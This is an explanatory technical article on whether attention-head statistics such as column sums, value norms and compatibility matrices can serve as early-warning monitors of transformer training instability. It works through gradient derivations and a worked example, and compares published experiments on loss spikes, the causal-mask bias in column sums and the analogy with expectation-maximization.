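# Attention statistics as monitors of transformer training: column sums, value norms and compatibility matrices

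## What happens inside an attention head, and what can go wrong in training

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Most layers contain attention heads, units that carry information from one position in the sequence to another. A large model has thousands of them. During training, engineers can log how much attention each position receives in each head, how long certain vectors inside the head are, and how those vectors line up with the error signal that drives learning.

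Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, proposed using these numbers as diagnostics. Positions that receive little attention would indicate unused value vectors, and the lengths of the value vectors would show when training is becoming unstable. They tested their equations on toy simulations with a single head and left full-scale training runs to later work. Most of the evidence for or against the proposal therefore comes from experiments that other researchers ran for different purposes.

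### One head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, and the arithmetic of an attention head has changed little since. For each of the three tokens "the", "cat" and "sat", the head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. Queries and keys determine where attention goes. The value is what a position contributes when it receives attention.

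Suppose queries and keys have four entries each. The query at position 3 is (2, 0, 1, 0), and the keys at positions 1, 2 and 3 are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). The attention score of a query and a key, also called a logit, is their dot product divided by the square root of the number of entries, here √4 = 2. Position 3 therefore has a score of 2 with position 1, 0 with position 2 and 1 with itself. The division counteracts the tendency of long vectors to have large dot products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next operation into a range where its gradients almost vanish.

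That operation, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The three powers are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Each query's weights sum to one, so more attention to one position leaves less for the others.

A model learning to predict the next token must not use later tokens. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. Position 1 can therefore attend only to itself. If the query at position 2 is (1, 0, 0, 0), its weights on positions 1 and 2 are 0.73 and 0.27. The table also gives a value vector for each position.

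| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of query 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights of query 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Weights of query 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Column sum | 2.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Value vector | (0.3, 0.4) | (3, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Value norm | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

The head now multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, which gives (0.47, 0.87) for position 3. A last learned matrix, the output projection, maps that short vector back to the model's full width.

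Two of the proposed statistics are already in the table. The column sum (or column usage) is the total attention weight that a position receives from all queries. The value norm is the length of a value vector. Neither is enough on its own to determine how much a position matters. Position 1 gets 67% of query 3's attention but contributes a vector of length 0.33 (0.67 times 0.5), while position 2 gets only 9% and contributes one of length 0.45.

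### The rest of the network, and a training step

In the original base model, Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 entries and eight heads in each attention layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 entries per head. They concatenated the eight outputs and applied one output projection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own projection and adding up the results. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which holds the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have contributed. A head with a near-zero output leaves the stream nearly unchanged, while a head with a very large output can outweigh everything else in it.

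Normalization layers control the size of vectors. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that a typical entry has a size of about 1. A single entry can still be much larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, gives its upper limit as the square root of the vector's width, or about 90 for a width of 8,192. But in models that normalize a head's input, the length of the whole input vector is nearly fixed, apart from learned rescaling. A value vector can therefore lengthen substantially only if the value matrix grows or the inputs turn toward the directions that matrix stretches most. Some models also use QK normalization, which rescales queries and keys before their dot product. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and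 colleagues (2026) report that 66.7% of runs diverged in experiments with high learning rates and no normalization layers.

Training adjusts all these matrices in steps. In each step, the model predicts the next token at every position of a batch of text, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the actual next tokens. Backpropagation then computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The optimizer moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small amount that depends on the learning rate. The largest *K2-Horizon* model, with 375 billion parameters, took 450,000 steps in its main training, each on about 33.5 million tokens.

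On its way back through the network, backpropagation also gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each head's output at each position: the upstream gradient. Compatibility, the remaining statistic, is the dot product of one query's upstream gradient with one position's value. It measures whether more of that value would help or hurt. Suppose the loss would fall if the output at position 3 moved in the direction (0, 1). The upstream gradient then points the opposite way, and its dot product with the value (0, 1) is negative, so more of that value would lower the loss. A positive compatibility means that more attention there would raise it. (Vaswani and colleagues used the phrase "compatibility function" for the match between query and key, which is a different thing.)

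### Values that nothing uses, and norms that keep growing

A dead value is a value vector that has no meaningful effect on any query's output. The head computes value vectors afresh for every sequence, so a token's value can be dead in one text and useful in another. An error signal reaches a value only through the attention weights, so a position that no query attends to contributes nothing to the output, and the head learns nothing from it. This wastes capacity but doesn't stop training. Whole heads can also be inactive. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of 14 working models had some heads that could be switched off with little loss of accuracy, so inactive heads alone don't show that a training run is in trouble.

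Growing norms can end a training run. Longer queries and keys give larger scores, larger scores concentrate the attention, and longer values make the output bigger. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes one configuration in which a few outlier heads came to dominate the scores. Uneven gradients accompanied the growth, and eventually the gradient norm of the whole network spiked. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a suspected feedback loop through the values in a model that makes predictions from tables. The value vectors partly cancel when attention is spread across them but stop cancelling when it concentrates, so the output gets longer even though no single value has grown.

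The last stage can be very quick. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) describes a small GPT-2 model without layer normalization whose largest attention score was 40,000 at iteration 6,750. The score reached 6.2 billion before the first non-finite number appeared 31 iterations later, at iteration 6,781.

Most jumps in the loss are milder than that. A spike is a brief jump from which training recovers; in a divergence, the loss rises and stays high. Half of the spikes in the first phase of the 375-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* run lasted four steps or fewer. Others forced the engineers to go back to an older checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, which they did 40 times. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens. Near step 199,555, the loss leapt from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarts from just before the jump mostly reproduced it, and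 the model got past that point only after a restart from step 196,000, more than 3,500 steps earlier. In that case, a warning would have had to come long before any sign of trouble in the loss.

### What a good warning needs

The number of steps between a warning and the visible rise in loss is its lead time. The signals that engineers usually log give little lead time. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the same series, lists loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms as the key signals. *K2-Horizon*, which covers the 375-billion-parameter successor, tests statistically whether the gradient norm predicts a spike. Each standard deviation of elevation in the norm during the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike. Between 11 and 100 steps ahead, the norm added no measurable predictive value, and the late rise may be the start of the spike itself. With checkpoints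 250 steps apart, ten steps' warning makes very little difference.

In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, by contrast, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately injected a fault into the arithmetic of attention. In one such run, the pattern of weight updates had become abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and gradient norm were both still falling.

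A monitor can detect failures accurately without giving early warning of them. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure from a training crash, in which language models fall into repetitive loops while writing. A rule based only on response length scored almost perfectly on a standard measure of how well it separated failed responses from healthy ones. It was useless as a warning because it fired only when the response had reached its length limit. A training monitor could likewise separate crashed runs from healthy ones without error, but only at the final step.

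Trying to detect failures early produces false alarms. Over 450,000 steps, a monitor that misfires once in 10,000 checks will misfire 45 times if it checks every step, and a separate alarm for each of a thousand heads would produce far more false alarms. De Negri and colleagues fix a tolerable false-alarm rate in advance, set the threshold on one set of data and test it unchanged on another. They also compare each monitor with random alarms, some of which will precede a failure by chance. A monitor with few false alarms can still give too little warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports a 2% false-positive rate but an average lead of 0.4 steps for a monitor of a different kind of training failure.

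A fixed threshold is also hard to set, because value norms differ in scale even within one model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that in Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. In *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem across runs with the spectral norm of weight matrices, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A value of 7.5 was harmless in one set-up, while about 2.5 preceded failure in another. An engineer can get around this by comparing a run with a matching healthy run, as Huang and colleagues did to obtain their reported 4,000-step lead, but someone who trains a very large model only once has no such run to use.

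A warning is also more useful if it points to the cause. Attention can become sharper because a model is learning which positions matter, so growing scores don't prove that something is wrong. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* includes runs that stayed stable with large attention scores when the inputs to queries and keys were suitably normalized. If a statistic responds to only one kind of fault, the engineer also knows what to repair. When Huang and colleagues injected their attention fault, the attention statistic fell about 13% below its normal level by step 15,000, while a statistic for the router, which assigns tokens to specialized sub-networks, had moved by less than 0.6%.

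A monitor is practical only if it adds little computation and memory use to training. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation of attention, never stores the full matrix of scores. Huang and colleagues regard both ways of getting the largest score out of it (rewriting the low-level code or computing the scores a second time) as unacceptable in a large run. Column sums have the same problem because they need every weight. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the weight matrix has 67 million entries per head, about half of them masked. A full set of compatibilities has as many entries and also needs the upstream gradients. Value norms take much less computation, because the head already computes its value vectors and there is only one norm per position.

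### An alarm is not an explanation

These requirements are all for alarms, which work if they go off before failures and stay quiet otherwise, even if nobody knows what the head in question does. Interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model arrives at its outputs, requires numbers that track a head's function, and those numbers might not change at all before a crash.

Attention weights are easy to picture, but they don't explain why a head attends where it does. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about an "Aunt Sally" with the name "Sally". Earlier work had shown that the model attended to the first "Sally", but not why it attended there rather than to another word. To switch the behaviour off, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10%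 of the heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a later one takes over. If so, a head that contributes to the behaviour can look dispensable because a later head compensates when it is disabled.

A single head may not be the right unit to measure. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained to track several independent processes, a task whose correct computation is known in advance. The model represented the processes separately in its residual stream, but it did not need separate heads for each one. The task fixed the combined output of the heads, and a statistic logged for one head describes only part of that output.

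## The gradient analysis that proposed the monitors

Agarwal and colleagues arrived at their statistics by working out how gradient descent changes an attention head. They analyzed a network with one head in one layer, no residual stream, no normalization, and a single matrix that maps the head's output to a prediction. In a network this small, every derivative has a short formula.

Let αᵢⱼ be the attention weight that query i gives to position j, vⱼ the value vector at position j, and uᵢ the upstream gradient at position i. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values, oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

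### The error signal that reaches a value

In this network, the upstream gradient comes directly from the prediction error. Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second token is correct. Subtracting 1 from the correct token's probability gives the error vector (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and multiplying that by the transposed output matrix gives uᵢ. The error vector shrinks as the prediction improves and is zero when the prediction is perfect.

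A small change to vⱼ moves the output at position i by αᵢⱼ times that change. The same value may contribute to many outputs, so the effects on the loss add up over all queries:

∂L/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢ

In the earlier example of "the cat sat", position 1 received weights of 1.00, 0.73 and 0.67. Its value gradient is therefore 1.00u₁ + 0.73u₂ + 0.67u₃, while position 3's is only 0.24u₃. Gradient descent moves each value opposite to its gradient.

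This equation is the reason to log column sums. A value gradient can't be longer than the column sum times the longest upstream gradient, so a position with a column sum near zero gets almost no error signal. But a large column sum doesn't guarantee a large gradient. If u₂ and u₃ are both (1, 0) and u₁ is (−1.4, 0), the three contributions to position 1 cancel exactly, and its value gets no gradient even though its column sum, 2.40, is the largest in the example.

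Agarwal and colleagues also calculate how one gradient step on a single value changes one query's loss. The step lowers that loss if the other queries using the value have errors in similar directions, and can raise it if their errors point the other way. When one query uses the value far more than the others do, its loss falls in proportion to the square of its attention weight. For the same error, a query that gives a value 60% of its attention gets 36 times the immediate improvement of one that gives it 10%.

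### Compatibility and the score gradient

Slightly increasing the attention weight αᵢⱼ adds a little more of vⱼ to the output at position i, so the derivative of the loss with respect to αᵢⱼ is the compatibility, bᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ. When bᵢⱼ is positive, a small increase in αᵢⱼ raises the loss.

Training can't change one weight alone, however, because the weights of a query sum to one. Raising the score of position k raises its weight by αᵢₖ(1 − αᵢₖ) per unit of score and lowers the weight of every other position j by αᵢⱼαᵢₖ. Multiplying each of these changes by the matching compatibility and adding them up gives the score gradient:

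∂L/∂sᵢₖ = αᵢₖ (bᵢₖ − b̄ᵢ), where b̄ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ

The term b̄ᵢ is the query's mean compatibility, weighted by attention. A position's compatibility therefore matters only relative to that of the positions the query already attends to. For example, if a query has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and compatibilities of −1, 0 and 2, the mean is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.1.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
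|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Compatibility | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Compatibility minus mean | −0.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Score gradient | −0.45 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Weight after one step | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The last row assumes a learning rate of 1, applied directly to the scores. Descent subtracts the gradient, so the first score rises by 0.45 and the third falls by 0.42. The value at position 2 neither helps nor hurts, but its score still falls slightly because the values the query attends to help a little on average.

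The three score gradients sum to zero. Oursland (2025) points out in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* that this is always true, so the gradient can shift attention from some positions to others but cannot increase attention to all of them at once.

Less obviously, the factor αᵢₖ in front can keep the score gradients small even when nearly all the attention is on a harmful value. Suppose a query gives 99.9% of its attention to a harmful value with a compatibility of 2, and the remaining 0.1% to a value with a compatibility of −2. The two score gradients are only 0.004 and −0.004, whereas an even split of attention would make them 1 and −1. The harmful value itself gets 99.9% of the query's error signal, so training in such a head is more likely to change the value than to move the attention.

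The error signal passes from the scores to the queries and keys. In the worked row, one step adds 0.45 times the first key to the query and subtracts 0.03 times the second and 0.42 times the third, with every term divided by the square root of the key dimension. This turns the query toward the key of the helpful value and away from the key of the harmful one.

### A loop between attention and values

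Agarwal and colleagues combine the two gradients into a feedback loop. If a value helps a query more than average, the query's attention to it grows. The query's error signal then makes up a larger part of that value's gradient, so the value moves further in the direction that helps the query, which increases its advantage over the other values. They expect repeated steps to concentrate attention on a few positions and produce specialized values, each serving its own group of queries.

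A small calculation illustrates the loop. One query attends equally to two positions, whose values are the single numbers −0.2 and 0.2. The upstream gradient is held at 1, so the first value lowers the loss and the second raises it. With a learning rate of 1, the attention on the first position rises from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65% over three steps. The gap between the two values stays at 0.4 in the first step, because both change by the same amount, and then grows to 0.5 and 0.7.

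In real training, the upstream gradient isn't constant. As the output improves, the error shrinks and every compatibility shrinks with it, which weakens the loop. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, measured this effect on an artificial task where only some tokens carry information about the answer. They fixed the share of attention on those tokens, trained only the value and output matrices, and measured how much the loss would fall if the share rose slightly. In their standard set-up, the loss got close to zero with only 20% of the attention on informative tokens. At 40%, the benefit of concentrating the attention further soon disappeared. A head may therefore stop well short of sharp attention because little error remains.

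Attention can spread out again after it concentrates. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer on random sequences in which each token either repeats the last one or comes from a fixed distribution, with one token more common than the rest. Attention first concentrated on the common token, which changed the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) in a way that gradually undid the concentration. Small differences among the rare tokens eventually started a new cycle. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern on two collections of ordinary text, WikiText and TinyStories. Their theoretical model uses the embeddings themselves as values, so it differs slightly from the head that Agarwal and colleagues analysed. But it shows that changes in content can work against the attention pattern that caused them. A fall in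 logged concentration may therefore be a normal stage of learning.

### The comparison with expectation-maximization

Agarwal and colleagues liken the loop to expectation-maximization (EM), a classical method for finding clusters in data. EM starts with a guess at the centre of each cluster. In the E-step, it computes the probabilities that each cluster produced each data point, which are called responsibilities. In the M-step, it moves each centre to the average of the data points, weighted by the responsibilities. It then repeats both steps. In their analogy, attention weights correspond to responsibilities and value vectors to centres. Training moves each value vector according to a weighted sum of error signals, much as the M-step moves each centre to a weighted average of points.

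Agarwal and colleagues call the comparison with EM a structural analogy. Their "data points" are error signals, which change whenever the network changes, and they don't derive a quantity that must improve at every step, as the likelihood does in EM. Another difference is that moving a centre in EM directly changes the responsibilities in the next E-step. In this one-layer head, attention weights depend on queries and keys, so moving a value doesn't change them until the score gradient has updated the query and key matrices.

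In a direct reply, Oursland works out where the comparison is exact. If the loss is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, one for each cluster, its gradient with respect to each cluster's distance from the data point is that cluster's responsibility, up to a sign. (This is a case of Fisher's identity, long known in statistics.) Gradient descent on such a loss makes the same kind of weighted update as EM, though it doesn't follow the same path. In an attention head, the softmax is inside the network rather than in the loss, and its score gradient contains the extra factor bᵢₖ − b̄ᵢ. Attended positions therefore compete on how much they lower the loss, whereas clusters compete on how close they are to the data.

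Oursland also uses the comparison to warn about instability. A cluster with slightly more responsibility gets larger updates, which can increase its responsibility further until it dominates. Full EM for bell-shaped clusters includes a volume term for each cluster that keeps the learned distances from collapsing to zero. Most neural networks have no such term and rely on normalization layers and weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) to control the geometry. This is a reason to monitor norms and concentration, but it doesn't give a threshold for either.

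### Whether attention settles before values

The EM comparison includes the claim that attention often stabilizes early, while values continue to change. The companion paper, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), reports this order in small transformers trained on tasks with a known correct probability for every answer. Once the right attention pattern had formed, the attention maps changed little, but the value vectors continued to spread out along a curve that tracked the model's remaining uncertainty.

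Oursland notes that score gradients vanish when all attended positions have the same compatibility, or when one position has all the attention. In either case, value gradients can persist as long as the output contains errors.

At the start of training, though, several studies find the opposite order. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) describe a translation model that first learns which output words go with which input words, while its attention is still uniform. It then learns to attend to the input word it already knows how to translate. They also built a training set that made the word pairs hard to learn under uniform attention. The model trained on it failed to learn where to attend and could not even learn to copy its input.

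*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) explains mathematically why, in a one-layer transformer with very small initial weights, the query and key matrices stay almost still until the value matrix and the matrices of the feed-forward layer (the part of the network that processes each position separately) have grown. All scores start near zero, so attention is nearly uniform. Chen and Luo expand the loss in powers of the initial weight scale, and the first term that training can change contains the value and feed-forward matrices but not the query or key matrix. The formulas of Agarwal and colleagues also suggest this order, because the value vectors, which are tiny at first, are a factor in the score gradient but not in the value gradient.

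A measurement in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) suggests how the two accounts fit together. The heads' average attention pattern changed little until about step 128 of training, then reorganized, and afterward stayed similar from one checkpoint to the next. A head's attention to different vocabulary items varied by a factor of only about 1.5 at initialization, which is what random matrices produce, and by a factor of more than 20 at the end of training. Attention can therefore look stable both before a head has started to learn where to attend and after it has finished. Column sums from the first steps are a poor baseline for judging later ones.

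The order and the final pattern also depend on the learning rates. Vashisht and Ramaswamy raised the learning rate of only the query and key matrices. In a six-layer model trained to answer questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a twentyfold increase raised the share of examples with high attention on the relevant tokens from about 13% to 43%, while the model's test score barely changed, from 56.1 to 56.9. On a grammar task, a hundredfold increase raised the share from 42% to 77%, again with similar accuracy. Two healthy models with the same architecture and nearly the same performance can therefore distribute their attention very differently, which complicates comparisons of column sums across runs.

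### The four proposed diagnostics

Agarwal and colleagues turn their analysis into four things to log, and give each a sentence or two.

| Statistic | Proposed use |
|---|---|
| Compatibility matrix | Find which values help which queries |
| Advantage matrix | Predict where attention will strengthen or weaken |
| Column sums | Find underused or dead values |
| Value norms | Flag instability, if norms explode or vanish |

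They suggest no thresholds, but they do suggest ways to keep training stable, such as normalizing the values or randomly dropping attention weights to weaken the feedback loop.

Anyone who implements the first two diagnostics has to check the sign of the advantage. Agarwal and colleagues define advantage as −(bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ) when they derive the score gradient, so a positive advantage means that more attention would lower the loss. They omit the minus sign in their list of diagnostics. For the worked row, the first definition gives advantages of 0.9, −0.1 and −2.1, but the second gives −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. An engineer who used the second definition and looked for the largest advantage would pick the most harmful value in the row. The same mistake is possible with the compatibility matrix, because the most helpful values have the most negative entries.

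The abstract had a similar problem. In the version of January 7, 2026, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that attention goes to values that are above average for a query's error signal, and that those values move toward the queries that use them. A later revision matches the equations. In it, attention goes to values with above-average loss reduction, and those values move to oppose the queries' error signals.

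Even with the right sign, advantage predicts only the direction in which a score will move. Predicting how fast attention will shift requires multiplying each advantage by its attention weight. In the earlier example of the stuck query, the neglected position has an advantage of almost 4, but its attention will hardly grow because its weight is 0.001. The matrix would still be useful there because it shows that the attention is badly placed, which the tiny score gradient does not.

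Column sums have two weaknesses. Errors can cancel, as already described, and under the causal mask early positions can receive attention from more queries than later ones.

Value norms are less closely tied to the theory, but the value gradient determines how they change at first. For a small learning rate η, one step changes the squared norm of vⱼ by about −2η Σᵢ αᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ. Helpful values have negative compatibilities, so they get longer, while harmful values get shorter until they pass close to zero and reverse direction. Successful learning therefore produces some growth in value norms. The norm could work as an alarm only if it grew differently in a failing run, and the derivation does not show how its growth would differ.

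### Two experiments on healthy toys

Agarwal and colleagues tested the equations in two simulations. The first used five positions, each with a random input vector of three entries and a random label from three classes. Because the labels were random, the head could only memorize them. They applied the formulas by hand for about 100 steps. The loss fell smoothly, and some queries came to concentrate their attention. The first query gave 68% of its attention to position 4, while the second query's attention stayed almost uniform, with weights between 0.15 and 0.24. The column sums of the final attention map range from 0.63 to 1.72, around an average of 1. No position was close to unused, so the run couldn't show whether column sums detect dead values.

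The second simulation used a "sticky" Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The sequence had 2,000 positions and used eight symbols. A symbol repeated with probability 0.3, and otherwise the chain was more likely to jump to a nearby symbol than to a distant one. The input at each position was a noisy vector of 20 entries that encoded the previous symbol, and the head had to predict the current one. The head could do this quite well by attending only to its own position, so it had little need to attend to other positions.

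Agarwal and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with an "EM-like" method. As they describe it, the EM-like method applied the value gradient directly to the value vectors and took small gradient steps on the query, key and output matrices. In one version of the paper, they report these results after 1,000 steps:

| | EM-like | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.8961 | 1.9177 |
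| Accuracy | 26.90% | 26.75% |
| Entropy of predictions | 1.9076 | 1.9276 |

Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. Guessing all eight symbols with equal probability would give 2.079, and the best possible value for this chain is about 1.883. The EM-like method got closer to the best value, and did so faster, but the difference in accuracy was three correct predictions in 2,000. Always repeating the previous symbol would be right about 30% of the time. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because if the EM-like method really moves each value separately, it can adjust 2,000 vectors of 15 entries, or 30,000 numbers, while plain gradient descent has a value matrix with 300.

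The latest version of the paper reports results over five random seeds and uses a ten times higher learning rate for the values in the EM-like schedule. Plain gradient descent learned very little in the time allowed, ending with an entropy of 2.077, almost the same as guessing. Agarwal and colleagues did not run plain gradient descent at the higher rate, so larger steps alone might explain the EM-like schedule's faster progress.

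Agarwal and colleagues also report that the EM-like method produced sharper attention. Vashisht and Ramaswamy's results suggest that learning values faster should have the opposite effect, because concentrating attention helps less when a head can quickly correct its values. In their simulations, nearly all the attention went to informative tokens when the query-key learning rate was 100 times the value rate, but it stayed almost uniform when the query-key rate was 100 times lower than the value rate. The loss went to zero in both cases. The two results may not conflict, because Vashisht and Ramaswamy compared models at the same loss, while Agarwal and colleagues compared them after the same number of steps, when one had learned more than the other.

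Neither simulation tests the diagnostics on a failing run. The loss fell in both, no value norm exploded, and nobody had to decide from the logs whether to stop training. The simulations support the claim that the gradient formulas describe how a small head learns, which is weaker than the claim that an engineer can use the four statistics to predict training problems.

### What carries over to a deep model

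The two central equations need very little. They follow from the chain rule and the definition of softmax, and as Oursland notes, they hold for any loss and for any softmax module, whatever surrounds it. In a model with a hundred layers, the value gradient is still Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢ and the score gradient is still αᵢₖ(bᵢₖ − b̄ᵢ). (Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that similar laws govern Mamba, a type of network that replaces attention with a running summary of the sequence. Oursland's argument doesn't cover that case, because Mamba has no such softmax.)

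The short formula for the upstream gradient uᵢ holds only when the head's output goes directly to the prediction. In a deep model, later layers transform that output and later attention heads carry it to other positions, so uᵢ depends on errors in predicting many different tokens. The formula isn't needed, though, because backpropagation computes uᵢ anyway. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) describes how to record it in trained language models. Backward hooks, small functions that run during backpropagation, save the gradient for every token at the output of the attention layer's projection matrix, without updating the model. Multiplying this gradient by the transpose of one head's part of the matrix gives that head's uᵢ. The dot product of uᵢ and the head's output then gives the mean b̄ᵢ. FlashAttention also computes the individual compatibilities during backpropagation, but in small blocks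 that it then discards.

Another simplification causes more trouble. Agarwal and colleagues describe updates to scores and values as if training could set each one freely. Training actually changes the matrices that produce them, and all positions share those matrices. If xⱼ is the head's input at position j, one gradient step on the value matrix changes the value at position k by

Δvₖ = −η Σⱼ (xⱼ · xₖ) Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢ

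The dot product xⱼ · xₖ measures how similar the two inputs are, so error signals from every position with a related input move a value. The value may move even if no query attends to it, and it may become worse for its own queries. The step also sums gradients from all the other sequences in the batch, so a dead value in one text can improve because a similar token was useful in another. The shared matrix also weakens the feedback loop somewhat, because a value can specialize for its queries only as far as the matrix lets it differ from other values. Oursland's version of the EM comparison accounts for this by treating the value matrix as the thing that persists and specializes over training.

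How far each weight moves also depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so a weight with a steady gradient of 0.03 moves about as far as one with a steady gradient of 0.45. The ratio between two weights' gradients therefore no longer gives the ratio between their speeds, and the combined step can point in a different direction from the gradient. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) corrects for this in a related setting. It adjusts each part of the loss gradient to match the steps Adam actually took, then estimates how much each part contributed to a feature over the course of training. A compatibility or advantage matrix needs no correction to show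 which values currently help, but it would need a similar adjustment before anyone could use it to forecast the next attention pattern.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their analysis assumes small learning rates and leaves out momentum, Adam and the noise from small batches.

Oursland's reply extends the theory and contains no training runs. Huang and colleagues, whose fault-injection experiments gave the 4,000-step lead described earlier, also started from the mathematics of attention, but they asked only where the damage from one known fault would first appear. For low-precision errors in attention, they identified the accumulated change in the product of the query and key matrices, where the errors build up in a few consistent directions. That is a property of the weights over many steps, and none of the four proposed statistics measures it.

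## Column sums: the causal mask and the test of discarding little-used values

Agarwal and colleagues propose finding dead values by their low column sums. The gradient formula gives this some support, as do experiments that delete little-used positions from trained models. But the raw sum depends heavily on a position's place in the sequence, and even a sum corrected for this doesn't show whether the model needs the value at that position.

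### Little attention means little gradient

The column sum of position j, cⱼ, limits the length of its value gradient to at most cⱼ times the longest upstream gradient. It also limits the value's direct effect on the head's outputs, because position j adds αᵢⱼvⱼ to the output of query i, and the lengths of these additions total cⱼ‖vⱼ‖. A value with a low column sum and an ordinary norm therefore has little direct effect on the outputs for this sequence.

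A heavily used value can still get no gradient if the error signals from its queries cancel. This isn't rare, because training tends to move values toward points where these signals balance. Setting such a value to zero would change the output of every query that attends to it, so a tiny gradient doesn't prove that a value is unused.

A column sum also doesn't show how the attention is distributed over queries. In a sequence of 1,000 positions, one query might give 90% of its attention to a name that the model has to copy, while no other query attends to that name. The name's column sum is then 0.9. A position that gets 0.1% of the attention of each of 900 queries has the same column sum, though no query depends on it much. Logging the largest single weight in each column next to the sum would distinguish these cases.

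### The causal mask favours early positions

If attention is uniform under the causal mask, query 1 gives everything to position 1, query 2 gives half to each of the first two positions, and query i gives 1/i to each of the first i. Position j receives attention only from query j onward, so its column sum is

1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/T

where T is the length of the sequence. For T = 8:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
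|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that can attend to it | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Column sum | 2.72 | 1.72 | 1.22 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.125 |
| Column sum per query | 0.340 | 0.245 | 0.203 | 0.177 | 0.159 | 0.145 | 0.134 | 0.125 |

Under a causal mask, if each query attends equally to every position it can see, the first position in an eight-token sequence gets almost 22 times as much attention as the last. In a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the first position's column sum is about 9.6 and the last one's is 0.00012. With attention spread this way, an alarm for column sums below a fixed threshold of 0.1 would flag roughly the last tenth of any long sequence, even if the head is healthy.

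Attention doesn't have to be exactly uniform for this to happen. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, prove that the expected column sum falls with position whenever all the weights in a query's row have the same expected value. The drop from position j to the next one equals the expected attention that position j gives itself. They also measured a head of LLaMA2 on a text of 3,600 tokens and found the same decline. A rule that kept the positions with the highest sums mostly discarded those after position 1,500. (The first position often draws far more attention than the mask can account for, which has other causes.)

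Dividing each column sum by the uniform baseline gives a corrected statistic:

rⱼ = cⱼ / (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/T)

A result of 1 means that a position gets as much attention as it would if every query spread its attention evenly. In the earlier example of "the cat sat", the baselines are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33, so the column sums of 2.40, 0.36 and 0.24 become 1.31, 0.43 and 0.72. Position 3 is the least used by raw column sum, but position 2 is the least used after the correction. Position 2 also has by far the longest value vector.

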